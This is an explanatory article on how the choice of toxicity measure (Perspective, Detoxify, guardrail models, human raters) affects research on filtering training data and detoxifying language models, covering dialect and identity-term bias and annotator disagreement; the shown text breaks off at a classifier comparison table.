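# How the choice of toxicity measure shapes conclusions about safe training data mixtures

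## What is a toxicity measure, and where does it enter research on training data?

A toxicity measure is any procedure for judging whether a piece of text is toxic, which usually means rude, disrespectful or hateful. The procedure can be as simple as checking the text against a list of swearwords or as laborious as having a panel of people read it. Developers of large language models rely on such measures because models trained on web text can reproduce the abuse it contains, and there is too much of that text for people to read.

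A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) across an enormous corpus. The sources in that corpus, and their proportions, make up the data mixture. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese-language models, describes a main corpus of 372 million documents, or about 318 billion tokens, from web snapshots, existing curated datasets, academic theses and public-domain literature. Before they settle on a mixture, developers usually remove duplicates, garbled pages and text in the wrong language. Many also apply toxicity filtering, dropping text that a toxicity measure flags. Every document in the Portuguese corpus has a toxicity score, and those scoring above 3 went into a separate subset, outside the pretraining data.

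Filtering happens before a model is trained. Detoxification is any method meant to make a trained model produce less toxic text, such as training it further on clean documents, banning certain words during generation, or steering, which shifts the model's internal activations as it generates text.

### Selecting the text and grading the model

Researchers therefore use a toxicity measure at two points: to select the training text and to grade what the trained model writes. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) did both in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They used Perspective, a free scoring service from the Google unit Jigsaw, to score the documents in C4, a large English web corpus. They then removed every document that scored above a threshold, the score beyond which a text counts as toxic. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.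 They trained a model on each version of the corpus, had the models continue a set of prompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective again.

They knew about the overlap. For a different method, which discards toxic outputs during generation, they trained a separate classifier so that Perspective would not be used for both filtering and evaluation. They still used Perspective to filter the training data because it matched the automatic evaluation most closely. This choice is reasonable for measuring how far filtering can lower a given score, but it is a weak test of whether the filtered model is less toxic by any other standard, because abuse that Perspective misses stays in the corpus and is missed again when the model's output is scored. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on detoxification, uses the open-source classifier Detoxify both for its filtering baseline and to score the finished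 models, and presents this as the best case for the defender.

### Four kinds of measure

The simplest measure is a word list, which counts a text as toxic if it contains any listed word. C4 was filtered this way, with a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. Welbl and colleagues point out that such a filter also removes texts that use the listed words harmlessly. It also lets through insults that contain none of those words.

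A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Classifiers suit corpus filtering because they are fast. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes one, Celadon, that processes 100,000 samples in 5 minutes, while the general-purpose language model Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct needs 3.4 hours for comparable performance. Classifiers differ considerably in what they score. Celadon covers bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, as well as violence and abuse. It has no dimension for plain rudeness, which is central to Perspective, so a page of untargeted swearing could plausibly score high on Perspective and low on Celadon.

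Developers also choose how to set the threshold for removing documents. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, applies two small classifiers trained on comments that Jigsaw released. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual model, trains its own classifiers for nine languages and removes the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. With a fixed percentage, the developer doesn't have to choose a score above which text counts as toxic. However, this method removes the same share of Polish documents as English ones, whether or not web text in the two languages contains the same amount of abuse.

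Guardrail models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models trained to mark prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms. A general language model can do similar work as a judge if a developer puts the criteria into its instructions. The definition is then easy to inspect and to change. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, observe that this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that developers track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions. Using a language model to judge every sample is also expensive, so *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for the data that developers use after pretraining, combines two measures. Detoxify first scores each sample on six dimensions. The example configuration accepts a sample if its highest score is below 0.1, rejects it if that score is above 0.5, and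 sends only the samples in between to an optional language-model judge.

Human rating is the slowest measure, and researchers check the others against it. Welbl and colleagues had at least three annotators (people who label texts) judge each continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. Nobody can do that for a whole corpus, and in *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score. Perspective's scores still depend on human judgement, since it learned from labels that people gave.

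### How Perspective works

Perspective has been the field's standard toxicity measure for most of a decade. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. A user submits a text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and can also request scores for narrower attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack.

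Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Whether such comments drive people away is open to doubt. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and an observational study in which toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger reply trees than non-toxic ones. Readers can also react differently to the same remark, with some leaving and others staying. The definition is also hard to apply when filtering a corpus, because a novel or a court judgment has no discussion for anyone to leave.

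The classifier's training labels follow a looser rule than its published definition. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed how the labels were produced from interviews, documentation and public code. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. The raters' instructions described a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Either condition is enough under this wording, whereas the published definition requires both. A crude joke that would drive nobody away fits the instructions but not the published definition, and so does a polite remark that would make people leave. Researchers who cite the published definition therefore describe a narrower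 category than the one the classifier learned.

Classifiers other than Perspective have also learned from these labels. Jigsaw released about 160,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia talk pages and roughly 2 million from the defunct platform Civil Comments for public competitions. Detoxify and the classifiers in *The Common Pile v0.1* were trained on the competition data. Researchers who replace Perspective with one of these therefore still rely on much of the same judgement about what counts as toxic.

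Input length is a less obvious problem. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation omits. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, cut its prompts to 20 kilobytes because that was the documented maximum. The first 501 characters are often enough to judge a forum comment, but a web page can run to many thousands, and anything toxic after the cutoff doesn't affect its score. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) may have run into the same problem. It scored ten documents whole, then as weighted averages over pieces of 2,000 and 5,000 characters, and the toxicity ranking of the documents changed with the method. This would be expected if only the opening of each piece counted. Short model outputs fall within the limit, so a researcher who uses Perspective both to filter a corpus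 and to grade a model is in effect using two rather different measures.

The score itself invites misreading. It expresses how likely a reader is to find the text toxic and carries no information about severity: a text at 0.9 need not be nastier than one at 0.6. Even as a likelihood it needs care, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Real corpora look nothing like that. If a score *s* is the correct probability in the balanced set, and a share *π* of the real corpus is toxic, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability:

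$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.7 then means a probability of about 0.21 in a corpus where a tenth of the texts are toxic, and about 0.02 where one in a hundred is. The formula generously assumes that toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, but an empirical test also found that scores overstated the probability. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had five annotators label 1,000 tweets addressed to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. A Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2 that a majority of annotators would call the tweet toxic. A filter that applies the same threshold to every source can therefore discard mostly abuse from one and mostly harmless text from another.

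Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. The largest group, 83 papers, uses it as a baseline for other detection systems. Another 61 evaluate language models with it, 50 measure online discourse for social science, 29 filter training data, and 18 are critiques. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model that saw the same excerpts agreed on the type of use in about 80% of cases, so some papers could belong in a different group. The 29 filtering papers also include work on data for later stages of training. Even so, more than twice as many papers evaluate models with Perspective as filter data with it, so any errors in Perspective will have affected the field's results at least as much as its training data.

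Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw won't directly help users migrate. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. After that date nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective measurement, which was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the models without public version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues have set out ten requirements for a successor and archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive for comparison with old results, but not to score a new model's output.

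### Two test sets: RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen

Much of the grading uses RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Gehman and colleagues built in 2020. They took sentences from a corpus of web pages linked on Reddit, scored them with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Cutting each sentence in half gave about 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 of them toxic by Perspective's score. The model being tested continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores every continuation.

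Write *s*<sub>ij</sub> for the score of continuation *j* to prompt *i*, with *N* prompts in all. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst of the 25 continuations for each prompt and averages across prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{1\le j\le 25} s_{ij}$$

The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5:

$$\text{PT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1\le j\le 25} s_{ij} > 0.5\right]$$

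On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48. Both metrics describe the worst of 25 continuations per prompt, so these scores do not mean that half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic. If every continuation carried the same independent risk of being toxic, a risk of 2.6% would be enough to produce the 0.48, because 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. The average risk is higher if it is concentrated in certain prompts.

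Expected maximum toxicity and probability of toxicity can also rank two models differently, even with the same classifier and the same outputs. Suppose model A's worst continuation scores 0.45 on every prompt, and model B's scores 0.10 on half the prompts and 0.70 on the other half. Model A has the higher expected maximum toxicity, 0.45 against 0.40, but its probability of toxicity is 0, while model B's is 0.5.

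Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own reading. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 documents from the web corpus, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. The samples are small and the judges were three of the researchers, but a drop is unsurprising because Perspective was built for human comments. Welbl and colleagues add that 20 tokens often give too little context for a judgement, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like a swearword.

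*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different weakness, abuse without abusive words. The researchers used the language model GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. For each group they collected 20 to 50 example sentences of each kind, taking some of the toxic ones from hate forums, and GPT-3 generated similar statements. Of the generated statements, 98.2% contain no slurs or profanity, compared with 26% and 30% in two earlier Twitter datasets. For 14,174 of the statements, they used an adversarial search procedure that gave equal weight, at each step, to GPT-3's next-word probabilities and a toxicity classifier's score. The procedure steered toxic statements towards wording that the classifier scores as benign, and benign statements towards wording it scores as toxic.

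ToxiGen labels each statement according to the prompt that produced it, so a sentence counts as toxic if GPT-3 was imitating toxic sentences when it wrote it. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed that 94.5% of the statements labeled toxic were hate speech. This supports the labels, but ToxiGen's notion of toxicity differs considerably from Perspective's. For example, ToxiGen counts a courteous sentence that attributes a group's success in sport to breeding as toxic, while it is debatable whether that sentence is "rude" in Perspective's sense.

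### Concept, definition and instrument

Hartmann and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between concept, definition, and instrument, which makes such cases easier to discuss. The concept is the broad, disputed idea, here toxicity or harm. A definition fixes one version of it, such as Jigsaw's rude comment that makes people leave a discussion. The instrument is the procedure that produces a number, such as a particular set of labels and a particular classifier, applied to the first 501 characters with a threshold of 0.5. Choosing this procedure is also called operationalizing the concept. An instrument can depart from its definition, as Perspective's does when annotators label a comment toxic for meeting only one of the definition's two conditions. A definition can also miss much of what people care about in the concept. When a paper reports that one data mixture yields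 a less toxic model than another, its evidence is about toxicity as the instrument measures it, and extending the result to the concept requires a separate argument.

Toxicity measures agree to some extent on how they rank texts. On a set of tweets, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify and of 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. Some of the agreement between Perspective and Detoxify arises because Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. More importantly, agreement on single texts does not guarantee agreement on mixtures. If two measures disagree mainly on one kind of writing, such as rap lyrics or posts by members of a particular group, the disagreement hardly shows in an overall correlation but still shifts the score of every mixture that contains a lot of that writing.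 The scores reported in an experiment on filtering, detoxification or added toxic text therefore cannot by themselves show whether a different measure would have ranked the same mixtures differently.

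## Do toxicity classifiers mistake dialects and identity terms for toxicity?

Toxicity classifiers tend to give high scores to harmless sentences that name certain social groups or are written in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Words such as "gay" appear so often in abusive comments that a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. The errors on AAE arise partly because the people who label the data mark some harmless AAE as toxic. These errors are harder to find because researchers use the same kind of labels to check classifiers' accuracy.

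### How an identity term becomes a warning sign

An identity term is a word that names a social group. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, report that early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also holds for the training data, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

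$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{"gay"}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports almost the same result from a direct count, in which 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay", regardless of the rest of the text, would therefore be right more often than not. The association with toxicity was weaker for "queer", which was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and for "homosexual", which was four times as common. "Feminist" and "atheist" were no more common in toxic comments than in comments overall.

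To isolate the effect of identity terms, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates with a slot for one. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" should be harmless whichever of their 51 terms fills the slot, and "I hate all ___" should be toxic. The templates produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated each term's false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences containing it that the classifier wrongly flags.

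They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to supply the harmless uses that the training data lacked. The passages were chosen so that comments with each affected term were toxic no more often than other comments of similar length. The gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, summed across terms, shrank by 29%. In a control model trained with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead, they grew by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. This small addition reduced the disparity but left more than two thirds of it in place, and it only helps with terms that somebody has thought to list.

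### Measuring the error without a threshold

A false positive rate depends on the threshold, and users of a classifier choose very different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore built their metrics on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier orders every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. They divide the test comments into those that mention a particular group (the subgroup) and all the others (the background), and calculate three versions:

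- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic background comments with non-toxic comments that mention the group. A low value points to false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares non-toxic background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value points to missed abuse.

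A small invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose a classifier scores two non-toxic background comments at 0.1 and 0.2, and two toxic ones at 0.6 and 0.8. Each row of the table shows a different set of scores for four more comments, all of which mention the group.

| Non-toxic, mentions group | Toxic, mentions group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
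| 0.05, 0.08 | 0.15, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, a harmless comment about the group (0.7) scores higher than a toxic background comment (0.6), so any threshold that catches all the toxic background comments also flags the harmless one. In the second row, a toxic comment about the group (0.15) scores lower than a harmless background comment (0.2). In the last row, the classifier confuses harmless and toxic comments about the group. The first two classifiers would look perfect if judged by subgroup AUC alone.

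Borkan and colleagues used these metrics to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the added harmless examples. On the template sentences, the first model's BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The model usually gave harmless sentences with the word higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it. The sixth model's AUC was 0.91. The AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

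Another of their metrics, which compares harmless sentences only with other harmless sentences, had changed much less. In the sixth model, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" still received a higher toxicity score than a harmless background sentence in about 95% of pairs. This might make no difference to a website that removes only comments scoring above 0.9. It matters more for corpus filtering, where Welbl and colleagues used thresholds as low as 0.05, because a modest increase in score is then enough to remove a document.

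The improvement was also narrower on real comments. Jigsaw had concentrated the added examples on short texts, and scores improved for most groups in comments under 100 characters but changed much less across comments of all lengths. Scores for comments mentioning Black or Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, did not improve even in short comments. Since documents in a pretraining corpus are usually much longer than 100 characters, there is little reason to expect that this repair helped much with corpus filtering.

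Other researchers have tried to reduce this bias without collecting more data. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* reweights existing training examples so that the identity term no longer predicts the label, and reports about as much bias reduction on three datasets as methods that alter the data. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) consider pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Some people are gay", which toxicity classifiers labelled toxic, and "Some people are straight", which they labelled non-toxic. One proposed remedy, "blindness", hides the identity term from the classifier. The two sentences must then get the same score, but the classifier also can't use the word when it is what makes a remark hateful.

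### When the labels themselves penalise a dialect

All of this assumes that the human labels are correct. Borkan and colleagues state that assumption openly, but it is doubtful for AAE. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned from geolocated tweets and US census data which words are typical of AAE and which of White-aligned English. The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.36 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

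A few swearwords common in AAE could produce such correlations, so the researchers recalculated the correlations, each time leaving out all tweets with a particular word. Nearly all the correlations held. The exception was the label "hateful" in the larger collection. Its correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing a variant of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves.

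Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive White-aligned tweets. For the label "abusive" in the larger collection, the false positive rates were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for White-aligned tweets. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem in the smaller collection, where the classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of White-aligned ones.

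Those two AAE figures can both be correct only if non-offensive tweets made up at most about 12% of the AAE part of the test data (0.057 divided by 0.463). The way the tweets were selected helps explain why so few were non-offensive. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from an online database of hate speech, and some of those terms are common in everyday AAE. The classifier was therefore trained on AAE mostly in tweets labeled "offensive", much as Jigsaw's classifier was trained on the word "gay" mostly in abuse. Biased labels and biased sampling both raise the toxicity scores of AAE tweets.

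The classifiers showed the same pattern on other tweets. In a general corpus, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. In another corpus, whose authors had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for White authors. This gap is smaller, but it doesn't depend on inferring dialect from vocabulary.

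Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found much the same with simple classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. They applied each classifier to tweets by users whose language was strongly Black-aligned or White-aligned. The classifier trained on the 25,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues also used labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of White-aligned tweets as offensive. A disparity remained when activists chosen for their expertise on sexism and racism, rather than crowd workers, had labelled the training tweets. That classifier was about twice as likely to label Black-aligned tweets as sexist as it was White-aligned tweets.

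### Do the groups simply differ in how much toxic text they write?

These figures don't prove that the classifiers are biased, because the AAE tweets in these collections may really be toxic more often. Sap and colleagues assume that they are not, and say that testing the assumption would take a deep understanding of social norms around profanity. Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a real difference. False positive rates don't settle the question either, even though they count only tweets that annotators labelled harmless. When a tweet is ambiguous, a classifier tends to predict the label that similar tweets usually had, so a real difference between groups would also raise the false positive rate for the group with more toxic tweets.

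Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contain the same word. Among tweets containing the n-word variant, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. One classifier labelled 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the White-aligned ones. Among tweets containing "bitch", another classifier still labelled Black-aligned tweets hate speech 2.7 times as often as White-aligned ones. Differences in vocabulary seem to explain much of the original disparity, but that explanation is hardly neutral when the words are harmless in the dialect concerned.

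Matched paraphrases answer the objection more directly, because they change the dialect but keep the message the same. Sap and colleagues took examples from the linguist Arthur Spears, who describes the AAE versions as inoffensive to AAE speakers. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. A difference in how often two groups are abusive cannot explain that gap. But this is one of only two hand-picked pairs, which show that the error exists but not how common it is. On random tweets from the general corpus, the correlation between AAE and Perspective's score was only 0.06, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 in the labelled collections. AAE is a minority of ordinary tweets, which limits how high the correlation can go, but the effect in everyday text is probably still milder than the labelled collections suggest.

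The other approach is to have people label the same tweets again with more information. Sap and colleagues had separate groups of crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each group. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could be offensive to anyone, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect, and 30.1% with the race. When asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only seeing the author's likely race made a significant difference.

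The tweets hadn't changed, so real differences between groups cannot explain the drop. The instructions may explain some of it, because they told workers that certain words and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, which nearly told them how to label the tweets. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were White, and annotators' identities and beliefs also affect what they label toxic. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a sizeable share of the "offensive" labels on AAE came from annotators who did not know, or did not consider, what the words mean to the people who use them.

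Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were. Outsiders can therefore measure Perspective's disparity for African American English (AAE), but they cannot tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

### Hate without slurs, and slurs without hate

A classifier that relies on particular words will also miss hate that avoids them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested for both errors in *HateCheck*, using 3,728 short sentences, each written to check one ability. They scored Perspective on its "identity attack" attribute, which is closer to hate speech than general toxicity is, with a threshold of 0.5. They also tested the commercial service SiftNinja and the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the 25,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues studied. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each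 classifier labeled correctly.

| Kind of sentence | Correct verdict | Perspective | BERT | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanisation ("[group] are scum") | hateful | 98.6 | 91.4 | 10.0 |
| Implicit derogation ("[group] belong in a zoo") | hateful | 85.0 | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | not hateful | 84.1 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| Positive mention ("[group] are great") | not hateful | 54.0 | 21.7 | 100.0 |
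| Reclaimed slurs | not hateful | 28.4 | 39.5 | 18.5 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | not hateful | 15.6 | 26.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless swearing | not hateful | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Perspective missed 15% of the implicit insults and almost none of the explicit ones. That is a good result, but the test sentences are short and blunt, and real insinuation often depends on background knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues cite later work in which Perspective systematically missed hate of that kind. Scores can also depend on the language. In another study they cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

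A perfect score on neutral and positive mentions of identity groups can mislead. SiftNinja achieved one because it flagged hardly anything, so it also missed nearly all the hate. Similar accuracy across groups can mislead too. Perspective was close to 80% accurate for each of the seven groups in the test, yet it misclassified nearly half the friendly sentences about them as attacks.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt, raise a more basic difficulty because whether they are harmful can depend on who uses them. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) collected 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs into each. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether each post would be harmful if its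 author belonged to the group that the slur names, and if the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if written by a member and 82.4% if written by an outsider.

Those percentages limit how accurate any measure that uses only the text can be. For about two thirds of the posts, the right label depends on whether the writer is a member or an outsider, so a fixed label must be wrong for one of them. If half the posts came from members and half from outsiders, even the best text-only classifier could be right only about 67% of the time, however good its training data.

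### Do language models judge any better?

A language model can at least take the author into account if the prompt includes that information. Dorn and colleagues tested three models from 2023, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, alongside Perspective and Detoxify, and gave the three models the annotators' definition of harm. When the author was a group member but the prompt did not include this information, the annotators had judged only 18% of the posts that GPT-3.5 flagged to be harmful. If GPT-3.5 had flagged every post, the figure would have been 15.5%.

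Telling the models that a group member had written the post helped only a little. Giving them four worked examples with explanations helped much more, at least for some models. The share of LLaMA 2's flags that were correct rose from 19% to 40%, and it still caught 78% of the harmful posts. Since 15.5% of the posts were harmful, these figures imply that its false positive rate fell from roughly 70% to roughly 20%. The models did worst on posts whose text made the author's membership clear, for example with a phrase like "some of us". Even with the worked examples, no more than 19% of any model's flags on these posts were correct.

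Dorn and colleagues made the test hard by choosing tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic, so the error rates, especially Detoxify's, are higher than they would be for ordinary posts by the same people. The three language models are also several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Switching to a different toxicity measure does not by itself remove the problem. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. A guardrail model's written list of harms could include an exception for reclaimed slurs or for AAE, but Hartmann and colleagues assess such models on their design and did not test them on dialect. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that detectors built on multilingual language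 models still perform unevenly across dialects. It adds that general language models used as judges are often poorly calibrated and inconsistent with local norms.

The most successful remedy in these experiments was to tell the judge who is speaking and show it how that changes the meaning. This is also difficult to do for a training corpus. A social media platform may know something about a post's author, but a developer filtering billions of web pages usually has only the text. A measure that guessed the author's identity from the text would rely on the same dialect cues that caused the errors.

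## Whose judgement do toxicity labels record?

A toxicity label combines the judgements of the people who happened to rate the text, usually by majority vote. Suppose ten people rate a post about a religious minority. The three who belong to that minority call it toxic, and the other seven call it harmless. The label is then "not toxic", the same as if all ten had called the post harmless, so a classifier trained on it gets no information about the three objections. If three of the seven were replaced by members of the minority who also called the post toxic, the vote would be six to four and the label would be "toxic".

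Real panels are often smaller, so chance also affects the label. If the minority made up 30% of the available raters and everyone voted with their group, a random panel of five would label the post toxic about 16% of the time, compared with about 2% if the minority made up 13%.

Some developers use the share of raters who chose "toxic" instead of the majority vote. The post then gets 0.3 from the original panel and 0.6 from the altered one. This score records how many raters objected but not who they were, and a threshold of 0.5 turns it back into a majority vote. Real raters don't vote in blocs as they do in this example, so the effect of the choice of panel has to be measured.

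### Who disagrees, and about what

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the US to rate 15 posts and then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swearwords but were otherwise harmless.

Raters' beliefs mattered more than their race in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, found these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Conservatives also found them less offensive than liberals did. The gap by race was fairly small, with Black raters giving the posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59.

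The pattern was much weaker for AAE. People with more racist beliefs were more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and White raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE. This seems to be weak evidence against hiring more Black annotators to reduce dialect errors, because the study had only about 83 Black participants and five AAE posts. The measured gap between the two groups was 0.14 standard deviations, but by a rough calculation the true gap could be as high as 0.37, larger than the 0.30 gap on the anti-Black posts.

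In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. This time, conservatives did rate AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. But some of those posts also contained vulgar words, and conservatives had objected more to plain swearing in the first study, so dialect may not fully explain the higher ratings. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the researchers call this part of the work a pilot.

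Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, chose raters by identity instead. They recruited separate US pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and control raters who belonged to neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, two thirds of which mentioned one of the two groups. On average, the pools' ratings barely differed. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were 0.96 times those for an LGBTQ rater and not significantly different from those for an African American rater. The gaps were wider for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

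The pools disagreed more on individual comments, and in both directions. Each of the two identity-based pools differed from the control pool by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for about 12% of comments. Some of these differences are due to chance, because two panels of five raters from the same pool would sometimes differ as much. In one of the most extreme cases, a commenter remarked sarcastically that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was Black and the victims White. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. In another, four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did.

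Goyal and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier on each pool's labels. The table gives each classifier's AUC on two test sets, with Perspective's for comparison.

| Classifier | AUC on HateCheck | AUC on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on control labels | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on LGBTQ labels | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American labels | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 |

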